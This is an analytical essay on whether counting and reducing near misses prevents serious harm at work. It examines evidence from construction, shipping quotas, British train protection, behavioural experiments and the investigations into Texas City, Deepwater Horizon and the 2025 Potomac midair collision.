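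Something other than the reporting could still explain the change in injuries. Managers who push for near-miss reports may also visit the site more often, spend more on maintenance and refuse to let crews rush. When their priorities change, they may stop doing all of these at once. Mckay cites two similar results from a 2003 review by Phimister. In offshore drilling, a tenfold increase in reporting accompanied a 60% fall in lost-time injuries. In onshore oil and gas, they fell by 75% when reporting reached one report for every two people a year. These may well be the Norsk Hydro figures again, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

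Nielsen and colleagues studied reporting schemes at two Danish plants and found different outcomes. With only two plants, it is hard to tell which of the differences between them was responsible. But the contrast shows that evidence from a single successful plant can be misleading, especially if firms whose programmes fail are less likely to invite researchers in or publish the results.

Cooling examined whether repairs explain the improvement, which the other studies leave open. He had previously seen a section of a large organisation give its staff a loose target of one near miss or hazard report a day, mainly because a client wanted higher numbers. Reports rose sharply, and several injury measures improved although hardly anyone seemed to be fixing anything. He then studied a large British construction company whose accident record had improved as it encouraged reporting. The company had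 too little data on its repairs to show a connection with the improvement. Most of the workers and supervisors who answered his survey thought repairs were regular and effective, but their opinion is weak evidence about what caused the fall in accidents.

If reporting can reduce injuries without repairs, looking for hazards may itself make people more careful. Cooling also considers the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because someone is paying attention to them, and the possibility that supervisors made repairs without recording them. A repair such as a guardrail keeps working after the campaign ends, but extra care would probably fade, as the Norsk Hydro result suggests.

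The results may also reflect a change in what workers recorded. A client who presses for more near-miss reports will usually want fewer injuries too, and workers can satisfy both demands by reporting more near misses and fewer injuries. None of these studies can rule this out for minor injuries.

### Why the studies count injuries instead of deaths

Deaths would be the best outcome to measure, because they are hard to hide and are among the harms that reducing near misses is supposed to prevent. But they are so rare that almost no firm could learn anything from its own figures.

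Suppose researchers compare deaths in two periods of equal length, before and after a programme that really does halve the risk. They want to use the usual 5% significance test and to have 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. If deaths are independent events, the count in each period follows a Poisson distribution, and there is a convenient approximation. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 0.5 whatever the average is, as long as the average isn't tiny. The difference between the square roots of two counts therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.71. For the test to have enough power, the expected difference must be at least 2.8 times this, or about 1.98. If E is the expected number of deaths in the earlier period and r is the fraction by which the programme reduces them, then

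√E − √((1 − r)E) = 1.98

Solving this for E gives

E = (1.98 / (1 − √(1 − r)))²

For a halving, r is 0.5 and E is about 46. The researchers would expect 46 deaths before the programme and 23 after it.

| True fall in deaths | Expected deaths needed in the earlier period |
|---|---|
| 75% | 16 |
| 50% | 46 |
| 30% | 147 |
| 20% | 352 |

Mckay gives the 2011 death rate in American construction as 8.9 per 100 workers, but it must be per 100,000. At that rate, a project with 3,000 workers would expect about one death every four years, or 0.08 in 15 weeks. To detect a halving of the death rate, the project would have to run for about 170 years before the programme and another 170 with it. In Yorio and Moore's study, each mine had a 1 in 300 chance of a death in a given year, so researchers would need to follow nearly 14,000 mines for a year before the programme and a year after to detect a halving.

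These figures assume that nothing else changes. To allow for a general downward trend, researchers need a control group followed over the same two periods. Chance then affects four death counts instead of two, so each group needs about 92 expected deaths in the earlier period, twice the number needed without a control group.

The formula also treats deaths as separate events. When one accident can kill dozens of people, researchers have to count fatal accidents instead, which are rarer. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, estimates that the average rate of fatal collisions, derailments and overruns was 0.17 a year in 2019. At that rate, it would take about 270 years to reach 46 such accidents.

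So researchers count injuries that happen more often. At the plant that Lander and colleagues studied, researchers would have needed about two years of data on either side of the change to detect a halving in recordable injuries. But ordinary injuries were a poor guide to later deaths in the American mines, so a programme could halve cuts and sprains without anyone being able to say whether it had prevented any deaths.

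### What reviews of the wider evidence found

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review of workplace safety measures. It covers 100 studies published up to July 2015, which tested 120 interventions. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 compared changes in a group that received the intervention with changes in one that didn't, and 54 used repeated measurements over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate.

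They found that engineering controls, such as machine guards and barriers, prevent injuries more effectively than other approaches. These controls work best when nobody at the workplace has to decide to use them. Programmes that combined several measures had moderate to strong effects, particularly if they included engineering controls. Efforts to improve how managers communicate about safety had modest effects over short periods, and safety training alone was ineffective.

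The review doesn't estimate the effect of near-miss reporting because it isn't one of the review's main categories. But the review suggests that a reporting programme's benefit will depend on how the firm responds. If a warehouse receives a report that a forklift nearly hit someone, it could put a barrier between the forklifts and the walkway, or remind drivers to look behind them. Both would count as acting on the report, but the barrier is much more likely to prevent an injury.

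Dyreborg and colleagues also note that the less effective behavioural programmes often tried to prevent all injuries through one general measure, such as training, without dealing with specific hazards. Interventions did better when they were based on firm evidence about what caused the injuries. This fits the hazard-class model, but the reviewers couldn't pool the results for every type of intervention, and they had only a few studies for most types.

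*Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses* (Woodier, 2023) examined near-miss programmes by reviewing 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other safety-critical industries, published between 2000 and 2022. Woodier also carried out 52 interviews with people in healthcare, aviation, shipping, railways and nuclear power. He found no evidence that learning from near misses had made patients safer, and only limited evidence that it had made other industries safer. Writers often assumed the benefit or inferred it from the common cause hypothesis instead of measuring it.

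This finding is serious because hospitals have borrowed near-miss reporting from industries that are supposed to have proved its value. Woodier also says the traditional theory behind it is unlikely to be valid for complex modern systems. His review can't show that, because a study needs so many deaths to detect an effect that one would expect little direct evidence even if near-miss programmes saved many lives. He still thinks near misses can be useful as one source of information within a wider system for managing safety, which is easier to defend than the claim that each report prevents harm.

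### Which near misses airlines learned from

A near-miss reporting programme can prevent accidents only if somebody acts on the reports. Commercial airlines ought to be good at this. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) put the risk in American commercial aviation at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Because there were so few accidents left to study, they asked whether airlines could keep improving by learning from near misses.

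Airlines improved safety after accidents, including accidents at other airlines. After near misses, they improved only when there were obvious signs of serious danger, and they concentrated on the kinds of risk that had already led to accidents. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) quotes Madsen as saying that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that events they consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

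Some of the apparent learning may be regression to the mean. An airline that has just had an unusually bad period will tend to do better in the next one even if it changes nothing. Regression can't easily explain why airlines improved after accidents at other companies, so at least some of the learning is probably real. But that improvement may also have come from regulators, who can order every airline to make the same repair.

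Airlines may still be choosing well despite this finding. In the invented warehouse, a manager would be right to ignore most of the falling boxes and study the forklifts. But as with Wright's two train drivers, an event may look benign only because of luck, and an airline that closes the case loses the chance to correct the mistake behind it.

The same rise in reports can affect safety differently at different firms. Suppose two airlines each receive 1,000 extra reports, 20 of which describe a serious hazard that isn't obvious. If one airline finds and fixes half of these hazards and the other fixes none, only the first will have become safer.

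### Automatic brakes on British trains

Britain's railways offer a closer test of the link between near misses and serious harm, because the industry has counted its near misses and separately estimated how dangerous they were. The near miss here is a signal passed at danger, or SPAD, in which a train passes a red signal without permission. *The Train Protection and Warning System*, from the project managers' association APM, lists fatal SPAD collisions at Purley in 1989, Cowden in 1994, Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Seven people died at Southall and 31 at Ladbroke Grove.

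The railway responded with the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which automatically applies the brakes if a train passes a protected signal at red. By the end of 2003, engineers had fitted it to every train and more than 12,000 signals, mainly at junctions and other dangerous places. RailwayPeople's *Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* gives the cost as £585 million and the expected benefit as 38 lives over 25 years, or £15.4 million per life. It adds that it would be several years before anyone could measure the true effect.

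TPWS usually stops a train before it can hit anything, but it doesn't stop drivers from passing red signals. Most SPADs were fairly harmless already. According to *Signals passed at danger*, a page by Britain's rail regulator, ORR, the track is usually clear for 183 metres beyond each signal, and most trains that overrun stop within that distance. The industry ranks each SPAD from 0 to 28 by what happened and what could have happened, and treats those ranked below 16 as carrying little or no risk. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), by the industry's safety body, RSSB, counts 288 SPADs in the year to March 2024, 71 of them ranked 16 or higher.

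In the table below, the risk in March 2001 is set at 100, and the later values come from combining the regulator's and the safety body's figures.

| Period | SPADs a year | Estimated risk from SPADs |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | over 900 | no comparable figure |
| March 2001 | – | 100 |
| 2005 (SPADs) and September 2006 (risk) | 339 | about 20 |
| March 2013 | – | about 12 |
| Year to March 2025 | 306 | about 10 |

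The number of SPADs has changed little since TPWS was fully installed. Network Rail's *Safety on the Railway* (2006) gives 357 for 2004 and 339 for 2005, and RSSB's *Data Insights* (2020) reports that the yearly total in March 2020 was the highest for 15 years. In the year to March 2025 there were 306, about 10% fewer than in 2005, while the estimated risk had fallen to 52% of its September 2006 level. The average SPAD had therefore become about 40% less dangerous. Judged by the count alone, the railway would have appeared in 2020 to have made no progress since 2005.

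RSSB calls the risk figure relatively volatile, because it depends heavily on a few SPADs in which the train reaches the point where it could hit another. The figure also depends partly on the assumption that the brakes will work. If TPWS stops a train a short distance past a signal, the event gets a low ranking, and the estimated risk falls whether or not the train would have collided without TPWS.

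ORR attributes the 80% fall between 2001 and 2006 to TPWS and other changes, including the removal of old carriages and better management of the human causes of SPADs. RSSB credits TPWS itself with a 60% reduction in the combined risk from SPADs, speeding and collisions with buffer stops. Network Rail (2003) reported that the most serious SPADs had fallen by 80% at signals fitted with TPWS. This comparison is more direct, but engineers fitted TPWS at the most dangerous signals first, so some of the fall could again be regression to the mean.

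The evidence on collisions is similar but thinner. After Ladbroke Grove, Britain had no fatal collision between trains for 25 years. In October 2024, two trains collided near Talerddig in Wales and one person died (RAIB, *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig*, 2026). Poor grip between the wheels and the rails was involved, and automatic brakes are much less useful on slippery rails.

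In June 2026 a train near Elstow in Bedfordshire passed a red signal at 58 miles an hour and hit a stationary train. White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* reports that the driver died and more than 160 passengers were hurt. Investigators are still examining why the train passed the signal. The collision's implications for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) depend on whether the system protected that signal and, if so, why the train didn't stop in time.

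The 25-year gap after several fatal collisions in a decade is encouraging, and its timing fits the introduction of TPWS. But the railway also changed in other ways over that period, and two fatal collisions within two years show how quickly such a record can look worse.

The period before TPWS comes closer to testing the reduction claim. Between the early 1990s and 2004, SPADs fell from more than 900 a year to 357, and Network Rail says the industry had made reducing them a priority. These counts are probably more reliable than most near-miss figures, because signalling equipment can reveal a SPAD that a driver doesn't report. The risk of a collision also fell by about 60% if every kind of SPAD fell by the same proportion, but by much less if drivers mostly stopped making small overruns at low speed. The fatal collisions of 1994, 1997 and 1999 are too few to show which happened, and SPADs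 weren't ranked by risk until 2001.

That approach may also have achieved most of what it can. ORR now considers the industry to be "at the limit of human reliability" and expects no significant fall in SPADs until the industry commits to a new train protection system. Drivers will keep passing about 300 red signals a year, so for now the number of deaths will depend mainly on what stops the trains afterwards.

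## Experiments and surveys on reporting and responding to near misses

Signalling equipment can reveal that a train passed a red signal even if the driver doesn't report it. But in most workplaces, managers learn of a near miss only if somebody recognises it as a warning and decides to report it. Researchers have used scenario experiments, surveys and trials of rewards to study how people make these judgements.

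### Judging a decision by how it ended

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

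Dillon and Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure, so the lucky manager may have decided no better than the unlucky one. The ratings alone can't show whether participants judged the lucky manager too kindly or the unlucky one too harshly. An outcome can also be fair evidence about a decision if the judge doesn't know everything behind it. But a near miss exposes the same weakness as a failure, so it should have lowered the manager's rating somewhat.

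Pilots made a similar judgement in a later experiment. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reports that 142 pilots read fictional accounts of colleagues who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The participants judged the flights that ended in a close call much like those that ended safely.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses also change what people do next. In one experiment, they showed everyone the same data on past failures but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. In another, students ran a vehicle's daily operations on a computer. They could consult estimates of wheel damage, and their payoffs depended on the results. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they didn't necessarily think failure was less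 likely.

A near miss justifies a little reassurance. Suppose a warehouse manager thinks it equally likely that forklift drivers who reverse without looking kill someone one time in 20 or one time in 200. Her estimate of the chance of a death each time is the average, 2.75%. After one such event that hurts nobody, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) lowers her estimate to 2.70%. After 20 harmless events, it falls to 1.8%. A single near miss is therefore almost no evidence that forklifts are safe, but it is good evidence that drivers reverse without looking. If she had thought they rarely did, her estimate of the total danger should go up.

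### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

People don't always find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using scenarios such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They included only good outcomes that depended on chance, not disasters averted by a last-minute effort. This restriction matters because some reassurance is justified when a safeguard worked. A speed limiter that stops a forklift short of a pedestrian will probably do so again, but if the forklift missed only because the pedestrian happened to be somewhere else, it could hit someone next time.

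In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" when people see it as a sign that they can withstand the hazard, and "vulnerable" when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. In the crane yard, a bundle might land on the walkway a minute after a worker has left it. The crew may carry on as before if the supervisor says that nobody has ever been killed in the yard, but they are more likely to fence off the walkway if he shows them the dent in the concrete where their colleague had been standing.

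In the experiments, people who saw a past near miss as a sign of resilience were less likely to take precautions against the next hazard than people who didn't see it that way. People whose information stressed how close the near miss had come to causing harm were more likely to take precautions than the first group. Dillon thinks near misses mainly change how people picture the danger and its consequences, and have less effect on how likely they think it is. If she is right, giving a crew more accurate probabilities may do little to change their behaviour.

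Expertise doesn't seem to reliably prevent complacency after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies of flood insurance and hurricane evacuation in which both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions after one.

AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for occupational hygienists, overstates the research when it calls it "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. Most of the evidence concerns hypothetical choices, and at least one study of real behaviour is evidence against this. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter, whose work Dillon describes, found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. The earlier evacuation played only a minor role in people's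 decisions about Fran.

A scenario experiment can show that reading about a near miss changes a rating or a choice, because the researchers control who reads about it, but it can't show how many accidents follow. Unlike someone reading a scenario, a forklift driver sees the pedestrian jump, talks to colleagues and works under rules that limit what he can decide alone. Dillon notes that nobody knows which interpretation prevails when people who have had resilient near misses compare experiences with people who have had vulnerable ones, and most crews contain both.

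How people respond to near misses could strengthen or weaken the claim that reducing them reduces serious harm. If harmless drops make a crew careless, preventing them might reduce deaths by more than the arithmetic predicts, but if the drops keep the crew alert, preventing them would remove a reminder. Managers can influence which happens. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research in which Madsen found that NASA catalogued its near misses better, and used them more, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of their projects.

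### How many events go unreported

Workers who see a danger may not report it. Researchers measure this by asking workers how many events they experienced and how many they reported. Probst and Estrada (2010), in *Accident Under-Reporting Among Employees*, surveyed 425 workers in five industries with above-average injury rates. On average, the workers left about 2.5 accidents unreported for every one they reported, so their employers knew of fewer than a third. Under-reporting was worse where workers thought the firm cared less about safety or where supervisors enforced the rules inconsistently.

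Bhattacharya (2019), in *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting*, cites earlier estimates that 50% to 96% of events in health care and 59% to 70% in shipping go unreported. He lists reasons including paperwork, embarrassment, fear of blame or legal liability, and reluctance to make trouble for colleagues. These reasons affect which events people report as well as how many. Seafarers mostly reported breakdowns, injuries and near misses that they had put right themselves, and tended to leave out events that might look like professional failures. Workers on the Danish oil platforms did much the same.

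Mohammadfam, Mahjub and colleagues (2015) add, in *Interventions to Promote of Safety Participation Using Generalized Estimating Equations*, that workers may not know what counts as a near miss, or may avoid reporting one because a long investigation would take up their time. A firm that investigates every report at length may therefore receive fewer reports.

A large online survey of workers in Japan found much less under-reporting (Yamamoto, Nagata and colleagues, 2024, *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers*). About 30% of the employees who met the survey's criteria, or 6,420 people, recalled a near miss in the past year. Of these, 1,349 (21%) had not reported it to their company. This is a share of people, whereas most other estimates are shares of events. A nurse who had ten near misses and reported one would presumably count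 as someone who reported, although nine went unreported.

The 5,071 workers who had reported a near miss then judged how the company responded. About 60% said it responded adequately by investigating the cause and improving equipment, 29% said the response was inadequate, and 10% said there was none. Compared with workers who got an adequate response, the odds of seriously considering leaving their jobs were 2.6 times as high for those who got no response and 1.8 times as high for those who got an inadequate one. Wanting to leave is fairly common, so these odds ratios are larger than the ratios of the probabilities. If 25% of the workers with an adequate response considered leaving, the odds ratios would imply that about 38% of those with an inadequate response and 47% of those with none did.

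Being ignored may make people want to leave, but people who already dislike their employer may also judge its response more harshly. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Their survey also can't show whether ignored workers stop reporting, because it left out everyone who had kept quiet.

All these surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. A driver who never noticed the pedestrian behind him can't recall the near miss, and one who hid an event from his manager may hide it from a researcher too. Both would make the survey undercount near misses, so the share that goes unreported would be even higher than it appears.

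### Quotas for ships

Some shipping companies have responded to under-reporting by requiring a minimum number of reports. Bhattacharya studied one with more than 50 ships. Until 2017, each ship had to report at least 30 hazards and two or three near misses a month. A hazard here is a condition or practice that could cause harm, such as a missing handrail, while an incident is an unplanned event that did cause a loss, from minor damage to a death. In 2017 the company raised the hazard quota to 40 and added a financial reward for the ship that reported the most hazards.

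| Average per ship | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 222 | 518 | 971 |
| Near misses reported | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Incidents | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The company's quota of two or three near misses a month is 24 to 36 a year, and the average stayed in that range every year. The near-miss figures may therefore reflect little besides the quota. Bhattacharya cites a separate study of 129 ships in which the average was nine a year.

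The hazard reports look no more reliable. In one ship's records for one month, a deck cadet had logged nearly 40 hazards and the senior crew had logged none. Bhattacharya also cites Lamvik and colleagues, who found that databases filled under compulsory reporting included reports of coffee spills, rotten fruit and a lack of beef on Wednesdays, alongside reports of blocked emergency exits.

Bhattacharya compared ships within each year and found no significant correlation between incidents and the number of hazards or near misses reported. He concludes that quotas increase reporting without reducing incidents, but his data can't establish that. He removed between seven and ten unusual ships from each year's sample, which left 50, and a sample that small can easily miss a moderate correlation. For near misses and incidents in 2017, the correlation was −0.18, with a confidence interval from about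 −0.44 to 0.10. At the lower end of that range, ships with more reports would have had clearly fewer incidents. He also compared reports and incidents from the same year, so any extra reports that ships made because they had just had an incident would hide a benefit from reporting.

Across the whole fleet, incidents fell by a third between 2015 and 2017, far more than chance would explain. Most of the fall came in 2017, the year of the higher quota and the reward. Bhattacharya says he can't attribute the fall to any specific reason, but suggests that replacing eight older ships with five newer ones may have helped. This is unlikely to explain most of the fall. The fleet had about 100 fewer incidents in 2017 than in 2016. To account for all of that, the eight old ships would have needed about a dozen incidents each in 2016, when the average was 5.2, even if the new ships had none. Better repairs,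 easier voyages or less reporting of small losses could all have contributed.

Bhattacharya also found that ships reporting more hazards reported more near misses, which he calls undesirable. But a captain who takes reporting seriously will report more of both, however safe the ship is. Bhattacharya treats the results as evidence against the view that reducing near misses reduces accidents, although he had no count of the near misses that actually happened.

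### Paying for reports

Mohammadfam and colleagues followed 75 first-line managers at an Iranian steel company, which paid them between $2 and $5 for each approved near-miss card to encourage reporting. Reports fell within a year, although the payments continued. In 2010 the company doubled the bonus for everyone, and 35 of the managers also attended regular meetings where they heard what the company had done about the reported near misses.

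| Average reports per manager | Bonus only (40 managers) | Bonus and feedback (35 managers) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2009 | 3.25 | 2.66 |
| Second half of 2009 | 2.20 | 1.29 |
| First half of 2010 (bonus doubled) | 2.58 | 3.29 |
| Second half of 2010 (bonus doubled) | 3.40 | 3.92 |
| First half of 2011 (after the trial) | 2.98 | 4.04 |
| Second half of 2011 (after the trial) | 2.03 | 3.34 |

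By the end of 2011, the managers who had received only money were reporting slightly less than before the bonus doubled, while those who had also received feedback were reporting more than twice as much. This fits the Japanese workers' unhappiness at being ignored, and suggests that feedback is a more effective way to increase reporting than a larger bonus.

But the two groups might have diverged even without the feedback, because the managers who received it were older, had nearly three more years of experience and earned about a third more. The feedback group also started from an unusually low 1.29, so it would probably have recovered somewhat without any meetings. Nobody stayed on the original bonus, so we can't tell from the trial how much the extra money achieved. The trial measured neither accidents nor the true number of near misses, so a manager who filled in cards about trivial events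 would have counted as a success.

### What a target does to the count

Firms disagree about whether the number of near-miss reports should rise or fall. In a study of 20 sites that Bhattacharya cites, eleven wanted the number to rise or stay constant, and the other nine wanted it to fall or had no view. Many oil companies require two to four near-miss reports a month from the tankers they hire. When a researcher named Anderson suggested to a shipping company's managers that doubling the requirement would make their ships twice as safe, none of them answered.

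The report count is the true number of near misses multiplied by the share that people report. A target can change the share much faster than a safety measure can change the true number. Suppose two ports each have 500 near misses in a year and their workers report 20% of them. The first port's manager asks for more reports and makes the work somewhat safer. The second port's manager promises a bonus if reports fall and lets crews rush.

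| | First port, year 1 | First port, year 2 | Second port, year 1 | Second port, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True near misses | 500 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Share reported | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Report count | 100 | 160 | 100 | 60 |

At the first port, true near misses fall by 20% but the share reported doubles, so the number of reports rises by 60% (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). At the second, true near misses rise by 20% but the share reported halves, so the number of reports falls by 40% (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6).

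A site that van der Schaaf studied had a problem similar to the second port's. According to Bhattacharya, senior managers there announced that high near-miss reporting was associated with poor safety. Reports then declined, while the number of near misses most likely stayed the same. Rewards for low injury figures can have a similar effect. In a survey by Glendinning, half of the organisations that used safety incentives said the incentives led people not to report injuries.

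A target for more reports does less to hide danger, but it produces many reports of trivial events. If the first port's 60 extra reports are all trivial, its manager has more paperwork and knows no more about what might kill someone. Crews may also stop reporting once they reach the quota, so that a serious near miss late in the month goes unrecorded. A manager who wants more reports in order to learn from them would do better to ask for particular kinds of event and judge the programme by the hazards it removes.

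### Counting without reports

Airliners record their speed, height, engine settings and much else throughout each flight. Many airlines routinely download these data and use software to flag events such as overly fast approaches or hard landings. The software flags these events whether or not the pilot noticed or would have wanted to admit them.

Recordings can also show how the share of events that people report is changing. Suppose an airline's software flags 80 fast approaches in one year and pilots report 20 of them, or 25%. The next year it flags 64 and pilots report 32, or 50%. Reports rose by 60%, but the two counts together show that fast approaches fell by 20% and that pilots became more willing to report them.

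Other industries can do something similar with the cameras that traffic researchers use at junctions, sensors that log hard braking in lorries, or gas detectors on a platform. Without such equipment, observers can make spot checks at random times. If they watch for 5% of working hours and see three loads fall, the best estimate for the whole period is 60, but the margin of error is wide because the sample is so small. Crews may also take more care while someone is watching.

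Two incomplete counts can give an estimate of the total. Suppose a yard's cameras catch 60 dropped loads, the crews report 50, and 15 drops appear in both counts. The cameras caught 15 of the 50 reported drops, or 30%. If the 60 drops they caught were also 30% of all drops, there were about 200 in total. This works only if being on camera doesn't change how likely a drop is to be reported. If crews mainly report drops that they know the cameras caught, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

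Automatic counts also have gaps, because the airline's software finds only the kinds of event it was programmed to find. It might miss a crew that misheard an instruction and flew smoothly towards the wrong runway. A small change in the speed above which an approach counts as too fast can also move the count as much as a change in how pilots fly. The recording doesn't show why an approach was too fast, so an airline that wants to prevent the next one still has to ask the pilots, who will answer more freely if they don't expect punishment.

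## What accident investigations found about earlier warnings

Software can count fast approaches that pilots don't report, but somebody still has to look at the count and act on it. After a refinery explosion in Texas in 2005, an oil-well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and a midair collision in Washington in 2025, investigators searched the records and asked people what they knew. Each time, they found earlier warnings.

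### A low injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the tower without letting any out. The level gauge wrongly showed the liquid falling, and a backup alarm failed to sound. When the tower overflowed, relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which a backfiring pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion and fires killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers, and injured another 180.

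The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated BP's management as well as the tower. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that a very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reached the same conclusion about all five of BP's American refineries. Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the panel accepted that BP had greatly improved personal safety, but found that managers had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

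Both can be true because new handrails, which prevent falls, don't stop operators from overfilling a tower. In the same way, the invented warehouse could record fewer events while its expected deaths rose.

Refineries normally have low injury rates. In Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, a speaker defending the industry's record says refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing as a whole. Bill Hoyle, a former manager of investigations at the CSB, replies that Texas City's rate was also very low, although its process safety programme was "in shambles".

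The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also concentrated on sites with high injury rates, and the CSB found that this drew attention away from rare catastrophes. Elliott and colleagues' comparison of chemical sites suggests that a high injury rate is a poor guide to where such catastrophes will happen.

But the injury rate can't be the whole explanation, because BP also had evidence that the refinery was dangerous. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 people had died there, and the refinery had released hazardous materials many times. The CSB's history of the site includes a 2002 study that warned of a major accident, a 2003 audit that found the infrastructure in poor condition, and a key risk for 2005 worded "Texas City kills someone". Attempts to remove vent drums like the one that overflowed went back to 1991. Meanwhile, BP set targets to cut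 budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005.

### A warning from another rig

Drilling crews fill a well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas below. When they replace the mud with seawater, which is lighter, they depend on a barrier such as a valve or a cement plug. If the barrier leaks, oil and gas can rise up the well.

On 23 December 2009, the crew of Sedco 711, a rig in the North Sea, were circulating seawater through a well when an isolation valve failed. They narrowly avoided a major blowout, according to Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711*. Fluid sprayed across the deck and workers ran for the lifeboats. The rig belonged to Transocean, which also owned the Deepwater Horizon.

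Four months later, on 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon were replacing mud with seawater at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, unaware that oil was already leaking in at the bottom. The blowout and fire killed 11 of the 126 people on board and injured 17 (Averill, Durkin and colleagues, 2022, *Deepwater Horizon disaster*). The presidential commission that investigated called the North Sea event an "eerily similar near miss" (quoted in Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*).

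The Deepwater Horizon's injury record could not have contained this warning, because the near miss happened to a different crew on a different rig, and injury records count injuries such as crushed fingers and falls on stairs. To judge the chance of a blowout, a manager needed reports of leaking barriers from the whole fleet.

Transocean put the lesson in a ten-page advisory dated 5 April 2010, about two weeks before the blowout. It told crews not to be complacent and to stay focused on controlling the well, and the Deepwater Horizon's crew received it, according to Fox News' *Safety warning preceded gulf rig blast* (2015). However, the commission found that Transocean had not adequately communicated the lessons, according to Process Engineering's *Silent killer on Deepwater Horizon*. Both could be true if few people on the rig read the advisory. Executives who were touring the rig on the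 day of the blowout later testified that they hadn't heard of the North Sea event or the advisory (Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*).

The memo might not have saved the rig even if everyone had read it, because a reminder to stay alert is a weak safeguard. Training alone did little to prevent injuries in the interventions that Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed. It also matters how general a lesson is drawn from a near miss. If an engineer had traced the North Sea event to a faulty valve, replacing the valve would have done nothing for a well sealed with cement. Tracing it to a crew relying on a single barrier while they pumped out the mud might have led the engineer to require a second barrier, or a stricter pressure test, on every rig.

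The offshore industry has made larger changes after disasters. After the drilling rig Ocean Ranger sank, companies overhauled how they trained the people who control a rig's ballast and introduced training simulators, according to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). Airlines also learned more readily from accidents than from near misses.

### Close approaches near Washington's airport

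On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was landing on runway 33, whose approach path crosses the river. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the same stretch of water. Its crew had told the controller they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, a practice called visual separation, but they had probably not identified the right aircraft.

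Even at the route's 200-foot limit, a helicopter over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and closer if it strayed over the water. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) collected records of earlier close approaches from every source it could find. The figures in the table come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

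| Events between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Period | Total | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 ft vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| Within 1,500 ft sideways and 200 ft vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Within 1,000 ft, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 4,067 | 65.6 |
| Within 500 ft, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 | 5.6 |
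| Airliner's collision-avoidance system told pilots to climb or descend | 2021–2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |

(The averages for 1,000 and 500 feet imply about 62 months of data, although the stated period is 86 months long, so some months may be missing.)

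The first two rows come from the same flights, but the looser definition gives nearly 180 times as many events. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that the first estimates the NTSB received conflicted with later ones, and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

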